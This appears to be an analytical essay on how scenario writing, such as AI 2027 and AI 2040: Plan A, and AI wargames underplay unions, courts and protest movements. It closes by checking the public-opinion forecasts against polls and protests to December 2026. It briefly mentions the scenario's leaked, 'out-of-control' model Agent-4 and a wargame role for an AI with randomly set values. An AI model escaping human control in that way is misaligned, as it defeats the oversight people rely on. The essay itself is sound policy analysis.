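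For *AI 2027*, the most important link is between unrest and the speed of AI progress. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and unrest has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of unrest is 30%, but someone writing about fast progress should use 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for this to some extent by including a massive backlash in October 2027, but no backlash succeeds in their race ending.

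### Why scattered groups drop out

A president has a place in the story whatever is likely to happen, because somebody will hold the office and have to respond to AI, even if only by ignoring it. A union or a residents' group gets an important part only if its success is the most likely next event.

Suppose twenty groups, including unions, state attorneys general and protest movements, each have a 5% chance of delaying the leading AI company by six months. A careful writer would leave out all twenty successes and would probably be right about each. But if the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group succeeds. Writing one period at a time, as the authors did, can have the same effect. If a movement has a 10% chance of breaking through in any three months, failure is the most likely outcome in each period, but the movement has a 57% chance of succeeding over two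 years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues dealt with a similar problem with companies. They invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real firm, but this also let them write about a leading company without first deciding which real one was most likely to lead. They could likewise have invented a coalition to stand for whichever outside group got furthest. Whether an event is likely enough to include depends partly on how narrowly the writer defines it.

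Such a coalition might still lose. One hostile Supreme Court ruling or one determined president might defeat most of the twenty groups at once, and the more their success depends on the same few people, the closer the combined chance falls towards 5%.

Mass action is also hard to predict, for reasons the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. All hundred end up rioting. If the person who needed one rioter now needs two, the riot stops at one person. A pollster would find the two crowds almost identical. A forecaster who can't tell them apart might reasonably give a riot a middling chance, and people writing a single storyline tend to leave out events with those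 odds.

Writing several stories helps only if the public has a role in at least one of them. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five stories but still dropped public backlash from its list of main factors.

### Scenes, numbers and authors

A writer can show a committee of ten debating and voting 6–4 in a few paragraphs. Showing several million people change their minds over a year is much harder, so *AI 2027* mostly reports public opinion as percentages.

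Those percentages can make the public look weaker than it is, because the share of people who rank a problem first is a poor guide to what the organised ones among them can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended their low forecast for AI in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem partly by pointing out that the poll is hard to move. They have a point, since only 1% of Americans named climate change in the spring of 2025. But climate change has also prompted a large protest movement, thousands of lawsuits and a great deal of legislation.

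The authors' careers may also have influenced what they described in detail. The team introductions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mention forecasting, AI policy, computer hardware and venture capital. Jonas Vollmer, for example, works at a fund that invested early in Anthropic. None of the introductions mentions organising a union, running an election campaign or studying protest. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the scenes inside OpenBrain are much more detailed than the march on Washington.

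This is only suggestive. Some of the people who commented on the work may have known a lot about mass politics. An author's background can help explain a mistake, but critics still have to show that the author made one.

### Who plays the public

The organisers of the tabletop exercises had to choose before play began which groups would make decisions. In the exercise that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, they gave each of about a dozen players a character with influence over AI development and its effects. Two played the US President and his chief of staff, another represented the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a roll of the dice.

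*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, by the AI Futures Project, lists the President, China and the head of a leading AI company as examples of roles in the game. Later games also had players for Europe and other AI companies. None of these roles is a voter, a union or a judge. The closest is the AI safety community, which consists mostly of specialists.

In one of the later games, the general public had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the time. This access made little difference to the outcome, and about five AI factions controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which ruled out most elections, trials and legislative sessions whatever the players did.

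A facilitator can announce that the public is angry, but the players then treat the anger as something to manage. A player acting for the unions could bargain, bluff, and call a strike when it would hurt the company most.

The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version of its tabletop exercise. *Rehearsing the Future* similarly argues for extending such exercises beyond military and policy elites to classrooms and non-profits. Both proposals would widen the range of people who play, but those people might still be given elite roles, such as the President.

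Governments' own exercises use similar roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players formed a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis. These roles make sense for training officials, but the *AI 2027* team also used its exercises as evidence of what would happen, and a missing role matters much more for that purpose.

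### The companies rehearse a revolt

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, first reported that by October 2026 executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major incident within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it holds exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

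The report is mainly about legislators, though the word "revolt" suggests crowds. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult, because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and anyone could already download capable models. The companies focused on educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Curi doesn't list any roles in the exercises or mention strikes, lawsuits or demonstrations.

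The plans are evidence against the idea that the public would do nothing, since executives don't usually prepare for things they consider impossible. But the executives expect public anger to reach them through Congress, whose members they can brief in advance. This resembles *AI 2027*, where the October backlash leads to subpoenas.

### A habit older than AI

RAND ran political games with much the same roles in the 1950s. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier described them in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959). Players acted for governments, while referees acted for "Nature", which covered events that no government controlled, such as famines, the deaths of important people and popular disturbances.

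Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, used scenarios to think about nuclear war and then about the future in general. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener extended existing trends into a "surprise-free" future, though they knew the real future would probably contain surprises. Their surprise-free future closely resembles a modal scenario. They largely missed the environmental and women's movements, which changed the law in many rich countries within about a decade.

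Companies then adapted scenarios for their managers. Pierre Wack, who led this work at Shell in the early 1970s, wanted to change how executives saw the oil market. A scenario written for a client tends to separate what the client can decide from what the client must prepare for, and the public usually falls into the second group.

People have objected to this for almost as long. In *The Future of the World* (2018), the historian Jenny Andersson describes a struggle between experts who wanted to predict and manage the future and others who wanted to open it up to more people. Robert Jungk, a writer and anti-nuclear campaigner in the second group, ran "future workshops" in which ordinary citizens criticised the present, imagined alternatives and planned how to get there. In South Africa in 1991 and 1992, 22 people, including trade unionists, business people and members of the African National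 Congress, wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios about the country's transition from apartheid. Most were leaders of some kind, but the scenario method also worked well with those whose organisations could call strikes and mass protests.

Nuclear weapons offer a rough test of whether the older forecasters were wrong to leave the public out. The public could not have influenced a president with half an hour to decide whether to launch missiles. But the historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) that decades of protest helped push governments to limit nuclear tests and weapons. A game that began with missiles in the air would have left out those protests, even if it portrayed the president realistically.

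### A plan with a similar cast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which can be used to test part of the explanation. According to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, its six authors are Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The first four also wrote *AI 2027*, and Alexander helped write both. Plan A is another year-by-year story, but AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so its authors were free to include events with only a 30% chance of happening. If commitment to the most likely storyline kept the public in the background of *AI 2027*, the public should have a larger part in Plan A.

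Voters do get a wider choice than in *AI 2027*. The 2028 presidential candidates face constant questions about AI and propose increasingly dramatic ideas. The consultancy SmarterX lists five competing plans, ranging from a lightly regulated race for superintelligence to a worldwide moratorium.

The President still takes the decisive step. In Alexander's summary for Astral Codex Ten, alarming incidents convince the US government that it is losing control, and a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation to China. The authors assume that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. They therefore worked hard to explain why China would accept the proposal, but could simply assume that an American president would make it. A mass movement might have been most useful in explaining how the country got such a president.

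Ordinary Americans then benefit enormously. AI becomes capable of most white-collar jobs, and voters respond with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say one aim of the plan is to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the plan as spreading power across more companies and countries.

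Alexander expects readers to wonder where the political will for all this would come from. He answers that voters, politicians and journalists would consult AI forecasters, which could show them convincingly that the recommended policies would work. His long summary doesn't mention unions, courts or protest movements. Workers who have lost their jobs can't strike, so they would have to defend their dividend mainly by winning elections. Around 2040, people give well-aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of everyday policy. Alexander doesn't mention a referendum on this, though few decisions would matter more to the public.

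Dropping the rule about the likeliest storyline therefore gives the public more money and more options, but not the leading role. This may be partly because the plan is meant for officials and so concentrates on what they should do. Alexander writes that the team moved its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off Washington policymakers. The team may also think, reasonably, that only governments can inspect each other's data centres.

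In a long comment under the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader praises the detail of Plan A but questions its politics. The reader doubts that an ordinary presidential candidate would connect AI with China the way AI safety specialists do, and asks why, if candidates are competing to sound dramatic, none of them promises to take over the AI companies. The reader argues that the government has legal powers it could use, voters dislike the companies, and a takeover is easier to explain than a treaty about chips. A list of the plan's political assumptions would have satisfied this reader. Others thought the plan too strange to persuade politicians, and the head of SmarterX doubted it was viable.

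Alexander's main reply is that Plan A sets a minimum standard, so when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, people should ask where it leads and whether that outcome is as good. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The executives in Curi's report are preparing for the same moment with different laws in mind. The plan's postscript adds that critics should compare it with real alternatives, not with a pleasant fantasy in which nobody makes hard choices. These replies defend an ambitious plan against people who think it is too demanding, but they don't answer the reader's question of why an angry electorate would choose it over something simpler.

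### Stories in which a movement leads

*Imagine*, by the think tank New Consensus, features an angry electorate, which is mostly absent from Plan A. In most months through 2028, several hundred thousand Americans lose their jobs to AI. The leading AI companies can't repay their debts because free models are just as useful, and their collapse makes banks fail too. Voters elect an independent president, who turns the bankrupt AI companies into public services. She then holds stadium rallies where people pledge to replace any politician who blocks her programme.

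Even this story favours a leader who makes most of the decisions, though she starts outside the elite. Kate Park is a 46-year-old General Motors engineer who loses her job and makes an angry speech to a local news crew. A hundred million people watch it within 48 hours. She spends two years talking to union leaders, factory managers, mayors and workers, and she chooses her cabinet in livestreamed conversations. Her supporters watch, donate, vote and attend rallies, but none of them is named, while readers learn about Park's father's career and her daughter's dolls.

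*Imagine* doesn't answer the authors' argument about speed. It contains no intelligence explosion, its movement has two years to grow, and the AI companies are already bankrupt when the public takes them over. It does show how much the links between shocks matter, because the crash causes layoffs and anger over the layoffs wins an election.

Nineteenth-century writers had already shown that a dated story of the future does not need a hero of this kind. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), American companies merge peacefully until the nation is the only employer. William Morris disliked the book and replied with *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which one chapter explains how a revolution began in 1952. Soldiers shoot at a crowd in London, workers call a general strike, and a civil war follows. Committees and crowds drive the events, and no single leader dominates. Although the public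 in Bellamy's story is largely passive, the book inspired readers to found more than a hundred political clubs.

### Telling form from fact

Elites might dominate these stories because they would dominate the events. A president can sign a treaty, an executive can switch off a model, and both may know about the model months before anyone else. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about the speed of an intelligence explosion, a story that gave unions and protesters equal weight would be less accurate, even though it would be more inclusive.

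The easiest way to test this would be to ask the authors for their probability that people outside government and the AI companies will delay the leading company by at least six months before superintelligence. If they said 60%, their single storyline would leave out something they believe. If they said 5%, it would reflect their view fairly, and critics would have to dispute the view itself. Their reply to Yitzi gives 30% for public unrest, but that doesn't settle the question, because they offered the figure as an illustration and unrest might not delay the company.

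Organisers of the exercises could gather more evidence by running the same game with and without players for unions, courts and state governments, and by starting some games three years before superintelligence instead of nine months. If the extra players often changed the ending, the usual cast would be distorting the results. If they never changed it in 25 games, that would support the authors, though the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Facilitators would have to decide whether a strike or lawsuit succeeded, so it would be worth having labour historians and lawyers run some of the games.

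The AI Futures Project's own guide to judging such stories, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, warns against consequences that a writer hasn't followed up and incentives that the characters ignore. By these standards, *AI 2027* should have said what Congress learned from the subpoenas of October 2027 and explained why no candidate in 2028 offers to stop AI, although most voters want that. Such a candidate might have lost, or won and broken the promise, but ambitious politicians rarely all pass up a popular position, and *AI 2027* gives no reason why they would do so here.

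## The forecasts about the public against the record to December 2026

Nobody will know until 2028 whether real candidates would all decline to campaign against AI, but other claims in *AI 2027* about the American public can be checked sooner, including two about late 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest. They base this on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, which don't help much in predicting the size of a crowd.

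### Two figures for one poll question

In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. But in their reply to the host of AI Explained, Kokotajlo and colleagues defended a forecast of 4% for that year. The 4% doesn't appear in the main narrative and probably comes from a footnote to the August 2027 section's remark that AI is "deeply unpopular with the public".

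On that reading, the two figures are compatible. The 4% applies to a public that dislikes AI but hasn't heard of Agent-4, and the 20% applies after the leak. The reply was loosely worded, though. If 4% of people named AI until September and 20% did from October to December, the average for 2027 would be 8%.

Both figures refer to a question that Gallup asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't offer a list of answers. People can name more than one problem, so the answers in July 2026 added up to 133%. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone that month, with a margin of error of four points. AI has no category of its own. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which about three of the 1,200 people mentioned. That category reached 1% in August, an increase of only a handful of people in a sample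 of that size, and stayed there in September and October, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected a low number in Gallup's poll because AI's scariest abilities would stay secret and because the poll's results are hard to shift, as climate change's 1% showed. The second reason has held up better so far. Hardly anyone mentioned technology to Gallup in July 2026, although the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's new models had made news in several countries in June. By October, as many people mentioned technology as the environment, at 1% each.

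But the poll can move quickly. Immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, after federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis. War in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In 2020 the coronavirus rose from 13% in March to 45% in April. The leak would have to alarm more people than the first weeks of the Iran war did for AI to rise from 4% to 20% within weeks of a newspaper story. That could happen, since the story in *AI 2027* describes a dangerous, out-of-control machine that could take most office jobs. But Agent-4 has not yet affected most of the people reading about it, whereas the pandemic had closed people's schools and workplaces.

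The same figures make it somewhat easier to believe that the backlash in *AI 2027* fades so quickly. In the real poll, the share of people naming immigration as a problem fell from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May, and the share naming war in the Middle East fell from 8% in April to 3% in July. People can stop naming a problem within a few months without an AI calming them, but that doesn't mean they have become optimistic about it, as the public in the scenario has.

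Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a result between the two figures. On the question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, their estimate for January 2028 was 11.7% in July 2026, down from 19.3% in August 2025. They still expect a very large rise from 1%, but they have become less confident that the public will put AI near the top of its list.

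### Wide hostility and low salience

Pollsters find hostility much more easily when they ask about AI directly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC Center poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, for a net rating of −20%. That rating is for the technology, and companies' ratings may be higher or lower. OpenAI's rating was −24% in spring 2025 and would have to fall another 11 points to match OpenBrain's in July 2027.

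Many people also support slowing AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. People can easily agree to such a pause, because the question doesn't mention any drawbacks and few would defend unsafe machines. Most adults in the survey expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. People who want a pause but don't expect one have less reason to campaign for it, which is close to the fatalism that worries Huang and PauseAI.

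Even if everyone who named technology in Gallup's October poll also thought AI was developing too fast, they would make up only about one in 64 of the people who hold that view. Part of the reason is that people can want AI to slow down and still worry more about other problems, such as the rent. In July, 28% of Gallup's respondents named the government or poor leadership, and 28% named an economic problem.

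Some concern about AI may also be recorded under other categories. A person who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might answer "the cost of living", and a programmer who can't find work might answer "jobs". But little of the fear of unemployment can have been recorded this way, because only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July.

Most U.S. workers don't yet feel personally threatened by technology. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry it could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. AI could come to matter much more to the rest if their employers started replacing people with it, whatever they already think of AI companies.

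Politicians have also had little reason to raise the subject. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers. This can become circular, since staff who think voters don't care about AI won't advise their bosses to talk about it, and voters then hear less of it.

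The midterms suggest that the staff were largely right. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities shortly before the vote. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that economic issues concerned voters most on the day. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own community. A voter may hold that opinion firmly and never mention AI when asked about the state of the country. The opinion can still matter a great deal at a county meeting where the data centre is the only item on the agenda.

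### Marches and rallies

*AI 2027* describes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but none close to that size appears to have taken place there by 5 December 2026. The best-documented marches against the companies racing to build more powerful AI were in other cities and drew hundreds of people at most.

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office, accusing it of breaking a promise about safety testing. Business Insider put the crowd at about 60. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of several AI companies in what they billed as the largest protest of its kind. A reporter there from *MIT Technology Review* estimated that a few hundred people took part. The marchers' complaints ranged from low-quality AI content online to human extinction, so the march was only partly about superintelligence.

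On 21 March, nearly 200 people, by the organisers' count, walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi organised the march, called Stop the AI Race, to ask each company to pause if the others would. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes another rally on 17 September, the last day of that large technology conference. A crowd in San Francisco can embarrass the companies, but the scenario's protest targets a government about to sign contracts with one of them.

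Protests about military use have had a different target. In August 2025 No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers, occupied part of the company's headquarters near Seattle over its business with the Israeli military. The Associated Press reported about 35 protesters on the first day, and police arrested 18 people on the second. The next month Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud and AI services. Microsoft said the *Guardian*'s reporting on mass surveillance of Palestinians had prompted its review, and that reporting probably had more influence than the occupation. Still, this very small group of protesters came closer to getting what they wanted than the people in either of the larger marches in 2026.

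Opposition to data centres is spread over hundreds of places, so it rarely produces one big crowd. When Tucson's council considered Project Blue in August 2025, local reporters described hundreds of residents at the public meetings, many of them mobilised by the No Desert Data Center Coalition. Their main concerns were water and electricity. People angry about job loss have mostly turned to strikes and contract talks instead of marches. Counting all these people as "anti-AI" protesters would give a bigger total, but many of them would not support one another's demands.

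Many Americans were willing to protest. Organisers of the No Kings demonstrations against President Trump estimated that nearly seven million people took part on 18 October 2025. The activists who oppose the AI race have a much smaller base, and the people who agree with them give the issue a lower priority.

*AI 2027*'s clearest prediction about street protest has so far been too high, which is awkward for critics who think it underrates mass politics. But the critics can reply that it misjudged where the public would act. *AI 2027* describes a national march and leaves out the local campaigns, which have held up more projects than any march has.

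### The claims and their dates

The table lists the main checkable claims. The companionship figure comes from a July 2025 AP-NORC poll and measures something broader than friendship, since a person can use a chatbot for company without considering it a friend.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Falls due | Latest evidence | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people fear that AI will take their jobs | Late 2026 | 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete (September 2026) | Met, though "many" is vague |
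| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | No Washington protest near this size reported | Not yet due, but likely to be missed |
| The leading company has a net approval of −35% | July 2027 | OpenAI −24% (spring 2025); AI in general −20% (March 2026) | Not yet due |
| 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend | July 2027 | 16% of adults had used AI for companionship (July 2025) | Not yet due |
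| 4% name AI as the most important problem | 2027, before the leak | 1% name computers or technology (October 2026) | Not yet due |
| 20% name AI as the most important problem | October 2027, after the leak | 1% name computers or technology (October 2026) | Not yet due |
| Most of the public wants to negotiate with China over a pause | November 2027, race ending | 64% think AI is developing too fast (October 2026) | Not yet due |
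| AI tops Gallup's list of problems | After the committee's vote, slowdown ending | 1% name computers or technology (October 2026) | Not yet due |
| AI is voters' top concern, and most want it to stop | March 2028, slowdown ending | Economic issues led in the midterm exit polls (November 2026) | Not yet due |

With so few claims due, the table shows little about the authors' skill. The 2027 figures also depend on events in the story. If no secret model leaks by October 2027 and only 2% of Americans name AI that month, the 20% forecast will be wrong, but the result won't show how the public would respond to such a leak. The 4% is a better test of whether the authors understand ordinary public opinion because it doesn't depend on a scandal, and it can be checked against Gallup's figures for the summer of 2027.

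The claims about attitudes are closer to coming true than the claims about priorities. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so majority support for talks with China would not be very surprising. But nobody asked the 64% about a treaty, and people who want AI to slow down may still want the United States to stay ahead.

### Decisions that may have followed public pressure

There is no documented case of public opinion making a frontier company delay or abandon training a model. In three cases, though, Congress or OpenAI changed a smaller decision soon after an outcry.

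The first is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Voters had opposed the ban by about three to one in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The rival explanation is that state officials defeated it. Forty attorneys general had written to Congress against the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. They wanted to keep their own powers, and Republican senators had reason to listen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a weaker five-year version with the ban's main supporter, Ted Cruz, but withdrew her support the day before the vote. She said it didn't protect children or creative workers, who include Nashville's musicians.

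The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the ban was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Public opinion probably helped by making the ban harder to defend, but the governors and attorneys general were responsible for much of the defeat. They would have had a harder time if voters had liked the ban. The administration returned to the idea within months, so the public won a delay in a federal attempt to weaken state laws, not a delay in AI.

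The reaction to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is a stronger case for public influence. OpenAI announced the contract on 27 February 2026, hours after the government had acted against Anthropic for refusing similar work. The next day, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose 295%, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Claude went to the top of Apple's list of free apps. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, though its count included people who had only shared its message. On 2 March, Sam Altman said OpenAI was adding terms against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. He admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

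Customers probably had some effect, because OpenAI renegotiated a military contract in only three days and Altman's remark was about how the deal looked. But OpenAI's employees were also objecting, and lawyers had pointed out gaps in the original wording, which OpenAI might have fixed anyway. The 295% rise in uninstalls doesn't show how much customers mattered, since the daily number was small to begin with and may still have been a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI still kept the contract. The Pentagon accepted the new terms quickly, which suggests that they didn't prevent much of what it had been planning to do.

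The fastest reversal followed complaints from people who wanted more access to an AI. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Altman announced that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. The complaints almost certainly led to the decision, though OpenAI's motive was at least partly commercial, because unhappy users could cancel their subscriptions. Keeping an old model running also cost OpenAI little. GPT-5 had made a poor first impression too, because the system for choosing between its versions had broken on launch day.

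OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The remaining users protested, but this time the company didn't reverse the decision.
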